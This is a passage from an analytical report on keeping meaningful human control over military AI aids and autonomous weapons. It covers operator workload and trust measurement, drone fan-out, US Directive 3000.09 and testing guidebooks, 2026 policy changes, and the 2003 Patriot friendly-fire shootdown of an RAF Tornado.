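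Critics of the weights argue that the comparisons take extra time and that weighted and unweighted scores tend to rise and fall together. In 2006, Sandra Hart, who helped develop the index at NASA, reviewed 20 years of its use. She found that the unweighted version was more sensitive than the weighted one in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

The weighting is also crude, because anyone who makes the 15 choices consistently will produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top aspect then counts for a third of the score and the bottom one for nothing, whether the operator thought the gap between them was large or small. People may also pick the aspects they have just rated highly, which raises the total.

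Two operators can give identical ratings and get different scores. A colleague who gives the same six ratings but weights performance at 5, frustration at 4, effort at 3, mental demand at 2 and time pressure at 1 gets a score of 57. Supporters of the weights could reply that the method is meant to do this, since people differ in what they find burdensome. Cain reports that many researchers consider such differences central to measuring workload.

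A programme can reasonably use either version as long as it chooses before the trial. It should also keep the six separate ratings, because a designer can see what to fix from an 85 for time pressure but not from a total of 72.

### Messages for Canadian soldiers

The Canadian Army has been giving soldiers a battle management system that lets them send text messages as well as talk by radio. Hollands, Spivak and Kramkowski (2019), in *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers*, tested how this affects workload. Soldiers worked through a tactical scenario in which messages came quickly or slowly, as speech or text. From time to time the soldiers reported the situation to headquarters, and the researchers scored these reports to measure situation awareness. They measured workload with the detection response task (DRT) and NASA-TLX.

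When messages came quickly, the soldiers missed more DRT signals and responded more slowly to the rest. They also gave higher ratings on several NASA-TLX scales, and their situation reports were worse. When messages came as text rather than speech, the soldiers had slower DRT responses and lower awareness scores. The researchers found no sign that text was a bigger handicap at the faster rate.

Text probably did worse than speech because soldiers need their eyes for other things, even though a written message stays on the screen and a spoken one is gone in seconds. AI aids that produce written summaries could cause the same problem, especially if they produce them faster than a human staff would. But the experiment used ordinary messages, and a good summary might replace ten of them.

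The button presses, the ratings and the reports all indicated that fast messages were harder to handle, and this agreement would give a tester some confidence in the result.

### Image analysts, whose hearts did not react

The measures agreed less well in a US Air Force experiment. Tripp, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures*, recruited 20 students and graduates of a school for intelligence analysts in Ohio. The participants watched one-minute clips of real aerial footage and counted, for example, the motorbikes in an area or the people entering a building. Experienced analysts had sorted the tasks beforehand as easy or difficult. Participants completed four blocks of five clips and filled in the NASA-TLX after each block.

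The participants counted less accurately on the difficult tasks and reported a higher workload. Two of the six scales accounted for the change. With colour video, the average score for mental demand rose from 17.7 to 21.7 and the score for effort from 9.8 to 13.4. The figures are low, probably because they already include the weights. Time pressure did not change significantly, which makes sense because every clip lasted a minute.

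Neither heart rate nor heart rate variability differed significantly between easy and difficult tasks. Earlier researchers had found that pilots' hearts beat faster during the more demanding parts of a flight, so heart rate can reflect workload in other settings. Tripp and colleagues suggest that their sensor or the setting may explain the result. Counting motorbikes while seated may also be too undemanding to affect the heart. With 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

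The eye measures produced mixed results. On difficult tasks, the analysts blinked more briefly, held their gaze on each point for less time and made shorter jumps between points. Their pupils also became smaller, although most studies find that pupils widen when people think harder. Perhaps the pupils shrank because the load was extreme, as some earlier experiments had found. Alternatively, the analysts may have moved their heads out of the camera's best range, since the signal was somewhat worse on the difficult tasks.

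The researchers chose a lenient statistical test because they were screening many possible measures. Three of the four eye measures only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05, while the duration of the eye's jumps passed easily at 0.002. A common correction for testing four measures at once would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and those three would then fail. A force would be taking a considerable risk if it bought an eye tracker to detect overloaded analysts on this evidence.

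### Soldiers on the move

The NATO group wanted to know which workload measures would work outside the laboratory. It looked at soldiers in several kinds of setting and found that a measure's usefulness depended mostly on how much the soldiers moved. Hollands and colleagues conclude that most measures are usable indoors, where people move little or moderately. Many ratings, performance measures and physiological measures also work in other settings if movement is limited. All existing measures have significant difficulties in large exercises where soldiers move a great deal, and the group found little research on such conditions.

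Cognitive load is hard to measure in the field. Running uphill raises a soldier's heart rate whatever they are thinking about, sweat and movement disturb the sensors, and sunlight changes the size of the pupils. Soldiers also cannot fill in questionnaires during an ambush.

Physical and mental strain are hard to separate, even in a treadmill study. In *Cognitive, Psychophysiological, and Perceptual Responses to a Repeated Military-Specific Load Carriage* (Vine, Runswick and colleagues, 2023), 12 civilian men carried 25 kilograms on a treadmill in three bouts of about 65 minutes each. During each bout they did memory tasks and decided whether to shoot at targets. Their performance largely held up, so a commander who looked only at their decisions would have thought they were fine, but the men reported increasing effort.

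Such experiments may underestimate cognitive decline in the field. Walker (2024), in *External Workload and Cognitive Performance of a Tactical Military Scenario*, notes that laboratory studies have mostly used a single task, usually carrying a load. Field studies, which add tasks such as evacuating casualties and moving under fire, largely report a faster and more extensive decline in attention, memory and reasoning.

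The evidence on workload is therefore best for operators who sit at a console, as many drone pilots and air defence crews do, and worst for a squad leader who approves a drone's proposal on a tablet while under fire. Armies want to give AI tools to both groups. The NATO group expects better sensors and AI-based analysis to make mobile measurement more reliable in the near future, but says that researchers still have to validate the methods.

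### When the measures disagree

Workload measures often disagree, even in good conditions. Cain describes flight simulator experiments by Walter Wierwille and colleagues, who varied one kind of demand at a time and tested many measures against each. When they made the aircraft harder to fly, only 5 of 20 measures were suitable, and only 3 of those 5 moved steadily in one direction as the difficulty rose. In separate experiments on radio communication and problem solving, 7 of 16 measures responded in each, and 7 of 14 responded for perceptual tasks.

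Part of the explanation is that people have several kinds of mental capacity. Listening to a radio and steering an aircraft draw on different ones, so a measure that detects the strain of one task can miss the strain of the other. Measures also differ in timescale. A questionnaire covers a whole shift, a pupil reacts within seconds, and an average heart rate can hide a minute of panic. People also change how hard they try. They may work harder to keep their performance up, as the men on the treadmill probably did, or give up on a task, so that both effort and results fall.

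The NATO group recommends combining ratings, performance and physiology, then examining how the measures relate to each other. It warns testers to expect some measures to move in opposite directions and others not to move at all. Averaging them into a single number would lose useful information. If performance holds steady but effort rises and DRT responses slow, the tester should suspect that the operator is using up spare capacity and will fail if anything else happens.

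Slow DRT responses alone aren't enough to establish that an operator is overloaded, because a bored operator may also miss signals. The tester can tell the two apart by checking what the operator had to do at the time. If the operator missed signals while three alerts were open, the cause was probably overload. If the screen had been empty for an hour, the cause was probably inattention, which taking work away would make worse.

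Testers can prepare for disagreements between measures by writing down which ones they expect to change and in which direction. Otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever measure supports the purchase. They can also record each person at rest first, as Tripp and colleagues did, because people's normal heart rates differ. They also need to check whether the signal got worse when the workload increased.

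### Whether AI aids remove work or move it

Patton and Rubinstein, who work for the US Army, warn that AI agents meant to help soldiers can make them perform worse. They expect multitasking and interruptions to be the main reasons. Their example is the Android Team Awareness Kit, a smartphone app with maps, video, messages, route planning and many other tools. According to anecdotal reports, soldiers using it can become so absorbed that a comrade has to guide them around obstacles.

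The researchers proposed to compare squads with and without the app in missions of 30 to 40 minutes, with events either spread out or close together. The paper presents a plan but no results, so it supports the worry but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

In a more recent study of civilian office work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Respondents' critical thinking had also shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into the task and overseeing the work. These findings are based on self-reports from office jobs, where people face no enemy and usually no countdown. Still, they suggest that AI can reduce the effort of producing an answer and leave people to judge it.

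A lower workload score is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and testers also need to know how many errors operators catch. Suppose operators rate their workload at 70 without an aid and catch 9 of 10 planted errors. With the aid, the rating falls to 45 and they catch 5 of 10. The aid has probably made the job easier partly because the operators are checking less. If they still caught 9, the aid would have reduced their workload without making them miss more errors, and they could use the spare capacity for other tasks.

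Patton and Rubinstein also suggest ways to reduce overload. Designers could combine steps that soldiers often perform together, or the software could hold back unimportant messages while the squad leader deals with urgent ones. Both ideas are sensible, but the second gives the software, or whoever sets its rules, some influence over what the leader knows. The software might hold back a message that looked routine but would have made the leader call off an attack.

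### Supervising several vehicles

Armed forces would like one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles, which makes the number per operator a question of control as well as cost. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two American computer scientists, proposed a simple way to estimate it in 2003. They called the result fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can run unattended / time the operator spends on it at each visit) + 1

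Suppose a surveillance drone can fly for 90 seconds before it needs a decision, and each decision takes 30 seconds. The formula gives 90 / 30 + 1 = 4 drones. But an operator who switches to another drone first has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. If this takes 10 seconds, each decision takes 40 seconds in total and the fan-out falls to 3.25, so the operator can handle three drones.

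Three drones would keep the operator busy for 120 of every 130 seconds, or 92% of the time, leaving only 10 seconds for anything unexpected. Two drones would take up 62% of the operator's time. The formula also assumes that the drones need attention at different times. If all three need a decision at once, the second waits 40 seconds and the third 80. At 15 metres a second, the third drone will have flown 1,200 metres before the operator looks at it.

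Better autonomy helps less than the formula suggests. If new software lets each drone fly unattended for 180 seconds and nothing else changes, the fan-out is 5.5. But because the operator is away from each drone for longer, catching up may take 30 seconds instead of 10. Each visit would then last 60 seconds, and the fan-out would be 4. The drones could fly twice as long unattended, but the operator could supervise only one more of them and would spend half the time catching up.

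Several drones are also likely to need help at the same time, because bad weather or jamming affects every drone in the area. As with the airfield alerts, a contract for "one operator for four drones" therefore has to state how many may need attention at once. A surveillance drone can climb and wait for the operator, and an armed one can usually hold its fire. A crew defending a base against several missiles cannot wait, so adding interceptors without adding people or time leaves less human attention for each launch.

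## Testing and approval before fielding: the US rules

Measurements of awareness and workload protect people only if someone with the power to refuse a system has to review them. For American weapons, that power comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. It mostly does not apply to software that only advises people. For both weapons and advisory software, most of the detailed methods for testing human control are in guides that programmes are not required to follow.

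The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Programmes planned around the 2023 text therefore need to check its requirements against any later version.

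### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The best-known rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The rule does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either.

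A weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and it should be clear which actions are theirs and which the machine will perform. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

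These rules correspond to some of the NATO group's six dimensions, particularly understanding of the system and the ability to affect its behaviour. They address time to decide only indirectly. The directive defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which they can do only if they have enough time. The directive sets no limit on workload.

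The definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as software bugs and jamming, so programmes have to address operator confusion too. But they only have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon, in the directive's terms, can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Applied to systems from earlier in the lifecycle, the definitions give these results:

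| System | Likely class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Airfield system that launches at a drone unless the operator forbids it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a staffed base against urgent or massed attacks |
| The same system, modified to fire at the people flying the drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Weapon that searches an area for anything resembling a tank | Autonomous | Yes |
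| Missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Separate software that proposes targets to a headquarters | Arguably not a weapon | No |

The airfield system avoids the senior review because the directive exempts supervised defences that fire only at objects. This makes some sense, since destroying a drone is usually less serious than killing a person, and a base may have only seconds to react. The programme still has to test the system, and officials should document, before development and again before fielding, why the exemption applies. The manufacturer could not exempt a different weapon by adding a mode in which the operator approves each shot, because a weapon that can also fire without that approval counts as autonomous.

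The treatment of semi-autonomous weapons is harder to defend. An operator with only nominal control has still formally selected every target, so a programme could call the weapon semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. That operator might have less influence than someone supervising an autonomous weapon with a good display and a reliable stop command. According to Just Security, some weapons capable of acting autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones, and only policy prevents their autonomous use.

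Commentators disagree about the remedy. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep the directive's structure and tighten its definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover targeting software that now falls outside it. But a kill chain can run through many programs and several headquarters, and its parts change constantly, so three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could end up reviewing software updates. A narrower fix would apply the review to any software whose proposals people approve faster than they can check them.

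### What the reviewers check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon at both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering joins them for the first review, and its head of acquisition for the second. Each can block the weapon by withholding approval. They have to verify these points, among others:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
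|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, interface, procedures and training allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits their consequences | Safeguards exist, and someone is monitoring changes in the surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | The programme has plans for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the system |
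| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For human control, the most important difference between the two reviews is the move from design to demonstration. A programme can present drawings of a display at the first review, but at the second it needs evidence that the display, together with the procedures and training, works for the people who will use it. The Department of Defense does not specify what kind of evidence is enough, so one programme might offer a trial with dozens of ordinary operators and another a polished demonstration by the manufacturer's staff.

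The first review can also come late, because formal development of a major weapon begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, and that of other programmes begins after the preliminary design review. By then a company may have a working prototype and a strong interest in keeping its design. The second review is harder to avoid, because "fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes.

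The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. The separate duty to test still applies, but a waiver removes the reviews in which three senior officials would have noticed that the tests were poor.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping ambiguities from 2012, above all the word "appropriate". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also objects to the waiver and the lack of transparency. A ship's missile defence and a weapon searching a town do call for different amounts of judgment, as supporters of flexible wording can point out. But unlike the NATO group's bracketed drafts, the directive never requires a programme to state which level of judgment it considers appropriate, let alone publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers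 set a demanding standard or accepted whatever level the weapon already allowed.

### The Pentagon AI office's guide to HSI testing

In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a guide that can help testers produce better evidence. It covers 13 concepts in human-systems integration and maps them onto John Boyd's four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The mapping helps testers find where control fails. For example, an operator who never saw a warning needs a different remedy from one who understood it but had no command that would help.

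The guide tells testers to combine observed behaviour, surveys and interviews. For the airfield system, they might collect this evidence at each step:

| Step | Behaviour | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Seconds taken to find the object | How easy was it to see what mattered? | Where did you look first? |
| Orient | Whether the operator notices a failed camera | How well did you understand the software? | What did you think its label was based on? |
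| Decide | Share of planted errors that the operator rejects | How far did you trust the label? | What would have changed your mind? |
| Act | Share of stop commands that arrive before launch | How much control did you feel you had? | What did you want to do but couldn't? |

Each kind of evidence fills gaps in the others. Suppose the log shows that an operator correctly rejected a false "hostile" label. If the operator then explains in the interview that they reject every third alert because the software gives too many false alarms, the decision was right only by luck. Or an operator may report feeling fully in control on the survey, while the log shows six stop commands that arrived too late.

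#### Golden crews

The guide also warns against "golden crews", hand-picked people who are better than the typical user. Programmes have reasons to use them, since experts are easier to schedule, break less equipment and make the product look good. Experts may also have helped to design the product, and so know about faults that no display shows.

Testing with a slightly faster crew can hide a large problem. The ordinary airfield operator averaged 36 seconds per alert and missed the 40-second deadline about 16 times in 100. Suppose a golden crew averages 30 seconds with the same four-second standard deviation. The deadline is then two and a half standard deviations above the crew's average, so the crew will miss it about 6 times in 1,000. The crew takes only 17% less time per alert but misses the deadline about one twenty-fifth as often. A buyer who saw only this crew would not learn that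 the design fails for ordinary operators.

Testers can avoid this by recruiting operators from the units that will receive the system, giving them only the training those units will get, and testing some of them at the end of a long shift. The manufacturer's experts are still useful in early trials, when they can find the equipment's limits before anyone uses it to judge the operators.

#### When to test

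The CDAO guide places HSI testing at several stages of a programme instead of leaving it to a final trial. At the airfield, operators could talk through alerts on a paper mock-up before anybody writes the software, then work with a simulator, and then use the real radar with live drones. The mock-up is enough to reveal that no screen shows which sensors are working, but probably only the live trial would reveal that sunlight makes the screen unreadable at four in the afternoon. Adding the missing sensor information takes very little work at the mock-up stage but perhaps months at the end, when programme staff are also under the most pressure to call the fault a training issue.

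### Measuring calibrated trust

An operator has calibrated trust when they rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. US Army researchers have worked on measuring this with more than 80 soldiers, about ten times as many people as in TNO's trial with the virtual robot dog. Other things equal, a sample ten times larger cuts the standard error to about a third, which matters because trust varies so much between people.

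Asking soldiers how much they trust a system measures their attitude. To find out whether that trust is calibrated, testers also need to know when the system was right and how the soldiers responded. Suppose the airfield software labels 98 of 100 objects correctly in clear weather but only 80 of 100 in fog. An operator who accepts 95 of 100 labels in both conditions hasn't adjusted to the fog.

Even an operator who does adjust may be rejecting the wrong labels. These are invented results for 100 alerts in fog:

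| Operator | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| C | 77 | 3 | 80 |

B and C both accept about 80% of the labels, which matches the software's reliability, and both might give it the same rating on a survey. Yet B lets through four times as many errors as C. B knows that the software is worse in fog but cannot tell which labels are bad. More warnings about fog would not help B much, but a display that showed whether the cameras agreed with the radar might help.

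Besides trust, a high acceptance rate may mean that operators are overloaded, fear blame for overruling the machine, or have no practical way to check it. Testers can distinguish these causes by repeating the trial with fewer alerts and asking operators afterwards why they accepted particular labels. If operators accept far fewer wrong labels when they have more time, the programme has a workload problem that warning them about overtrust won't solve.

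### What the 2025 guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is for government teams that test systems during development. It includes a table of recommended actions for human systems integration (HSI) concepts, which draws on frameworks from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It also connects these concepts with the technical problems of testing AI.

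Machine learning makes exhaustive testing impossible. A model may respond unpredictably to a small change in its input, its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data, and its millions of parameters have no simple meaning. Developers also change it often. Success in one set of trials is therefore weaker evidence of performance in other conditions than it would be for ordinary software. The guidebook's main advice is to involve testers from the start, check that every requirement can be tested at a realistic cost, and use test results to shape the plan for how troops will use the system. According to the guidebook, early testing in areas such as calibrated trust and human-machine teaming will prevent expensive rework.

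It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. Engineers might prove that the airfield software never launches after receiving a stop command. Trials with people remain necessary because engineers cannot prove that a tired operator will send the command.

The guidebook leaves out systems whose only AI follows rules written by people, such as expert systems, because standard software tests can handle them. This exclusion makes sense for engineering but is less useful for human control, since people in Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment lost understanding while working with such a program. The first edition also postpones most discussion of generative AI, although armies already want language models to draft plans for commanders.

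A companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. It covers systems that remove operators or greatly reduce their involvement.

#### How many trials are enough

One invented requirement for the airfield system was that a single command stop the launch in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. Running 1,000 trials and allowing one failure would be a weak test of this requirement, because a system that fails twice as often as permitted would pass about 41% of the time.

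To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would probably have failed at least once:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

That means nearly 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers won't launch 3,000 interceptors to test a button, so they have to run most of the trials in a simulator and use a smaller number of live launches to check that the simulator is realistic. After every significant software change, they have to decide how many trials to repeat.

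Requirements for people are usually less strict than a requirement that a machine almost never fail, so testing them can take far fewer trials. If operators must notice a failed camera in at least 19 of 20 cases, the same calculation gives 59 trials without a miss. Twelve operators could do five each in a few days, though a cautious tester would recruit more because results from the same person are not independent.

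### Binding rules and advice

The Pentagon's documents look alike, but a programme can ignore some of them without breaking any rule.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | January 2023 | Binding within the department, though officials can waive the senior review |
| Instruction 5000.95 on HSI in acquisition | April 2022 | Binding |
| Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI and autonomous systems | December 2024 | Binding |
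| CDAO guide to HSI testing | 2024 | Advice |
| Developmental-test guidebook for AI | February 2025 | Advice |
| Developmental-test guidebook for autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice |

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the last trials before fielding. The director of operational test and evaluation approved it partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09. A tester can insist on what the manual requires, but someone who wants to keep a golden crew out of a developmental trial has to persuade the programme manager or get the condition into the contract.

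Testers can revise advice quickly, while a rule that fixed today's methods might force programmes to keep using a poor questionnaire for ten years. But when money runs short, managers tend to protect the work that rules require. A rule could make the basic duties binding, such as running trials with representative users and planted errors, while methods such as the choice of survey remain advisory.

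### A notional programme on the Software Acquisition Pathway

The US military mostly acquires decision-support systems as software, outside Directive 3000.09. It normally uses the Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure meant to deliver software in frequent small releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives programme offices enough guidance to buy AI.

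The two Purdue University researchers made up two programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software. They broke each into steps and followed it through the pathway's planning phase, in which an office must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. At each step, they checked whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed. They looked for eight properties that set AI apart from other software, including its dependence on data, its tendency to drift as conditions change, and its need for human oversight.

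The pathway worked well for building software in modules and for general cybersecurity. Guidance was weak or absent on governing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it and handling a decline in performance. Some of the missing material, such as controls for human oversight, was scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the strategies that an office must write. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own interpretations, which will differ.

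Their list of documents that a software programme might use has 20 entries, from instructions on cost analysis to a toolkit for responsible AI. An office buying software that proposes targets to a headquarters could write an acceptable test strategy with detailed sections on hacking and response times, yet never plan to measure how many bad proposals the staff catch. Human control could be left out without anyone deciding to omit it, because the template wouldn't have required it.

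Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the existing documents. Changing the documents would probably do more for human control and cost less. For example, programmes could be required to state in the test strategy who will use the system, how many errors they must catch and under what workload. The study is limited as evidence because it assesses documents and a made-up programme. In practice, experienced officials may fill the gaps from memory, or may do worse than the documents suggest.

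Britain has taken a broader approach. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that covers AI across defence, including targeting aids that are not weapons, which closes the gap in scope in Directive 3000.09. It also requires the main parts of the ministry to name senior officers responsible for AI. But the British principles, which include "human-centricity" and "understanding", are no more measurable than "appropriate levels of human judgment", so British programmes still have to turn them into figures.

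### Faster fielding or fuller testing

American policy since 2025 has favoured speed. In May of that year Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46, less than six months after Manual 5000.101 took effect. He argued that some of the office's work was redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of their own trials, so it is reasonable to look for duplication, but this office exists to judge weapons independently of the people who want them.

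Directive 3000.09 also depends on that office. Its director oversees standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the systems under its oversight have met the standards, and decides what data to collect after fielding. Half the staff can still do this for a few weapons. If the number of autonomous systems rises, they will have to examine each one less closely or leave more of them to the services. The expected saving is about 2% of the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI in the 2026 financial year, which Lugo and Davis put at $13.4 billion.

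The June 2026 memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum still calls for rigorous evaluation, a test range for AI and a training curriculum. It gives officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods.

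It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The NATO group's description is stricter, because someone who monitored a system but misunderstood it, and corrected it only after the damage was done, could arguably still meet the American definition.

Contracts became part of this argument early in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for any lawful purpose. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. The memorandum has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces rely on, and must end contracts with firms that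 repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, interpret this as aimed at companies that want to limit government use. It is reasonable to argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use force. But a supplier may refuse a use because it knows its model is unreliable at the task, and testers need to know that even if the supplier has no veto.

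The Pentagon has also been reorganising. Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

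Congress has begun work on its own rules. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

Defences against drones are the best test of the argument for speed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's guidance to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons. If an airfield waits a year for a perfectly tested system, its crews spend that year exposed to attack. Drone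 designs may also change so quickly that a long trial ends up testing a defence against outdated drones.

The same airfield system is already exempt from the senior review. If its programme now loses other approvals too, the trials may be the last safeguard, so it matters which delays the reformers remove. Cutting the months spent waiting for signatures would lose no information about the operator. But a week in a simulator with twelve ordinary operators can reveal that they miss one deadline in six, and it hardly delays delivery if the programme plans it from the start.

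A force that needs the system quickly could also field it in stages. Operators might begin with one drone alert at a time, in clear weather and away from civilian flight paths, while the programme runs the harder trials. Commanders would then widen the limits only where the results supported it. This gives the base some protection early, but it works only if somebody has the authority to keep the limits in place when the first large attack comes before the trials are finished.

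## Training and supervision: the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The US Army introduced Patriot, its main air-defence missile system, in 1984 and instructed crews to leave the automatic mode off. In 1991, in the first war where the mode looked useful, crews turned it on to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came to rely on it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three men.

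### What the crews were supervising

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control van, and it reports to a battalion command post that coordinates several batteries. The software tracks objects and classifies them by features such as their flight path and whether they answer a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF).

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as the imaginary airfield system does. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, considers Safeguard's logic reasonable for its original purpose but too "brittle" for Patriot, which operates at lower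 altitudes, where traffic is heavier and harder to identify. Automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, so crews had few ways to influence an engagement once they switched it on.

Crews used the Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the system's apparent success against Scuds, which analysts later disputed, made the Army complacent. By 2003, a crew's main job was to watch an automatic process that they seldom had reason to question.

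### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

At nearly three in the morning local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

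The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors that the RAF's board of inquiry found. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the sky.

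The crew checked the object by sending an IFF challenge, but the software had already used the missing IFF reply as one of the features to classify it. The challenge therefore gave them almost no independent evidence. An independent check would have needed another source, such as the battalion's picture of friendly flights.

The RAF board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board's estimate is probably better, since the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley gives his figure in passing. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough for a radio call. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been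 dangerous if the original classification had been right.

US Central Command found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but thought the rules were too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft.

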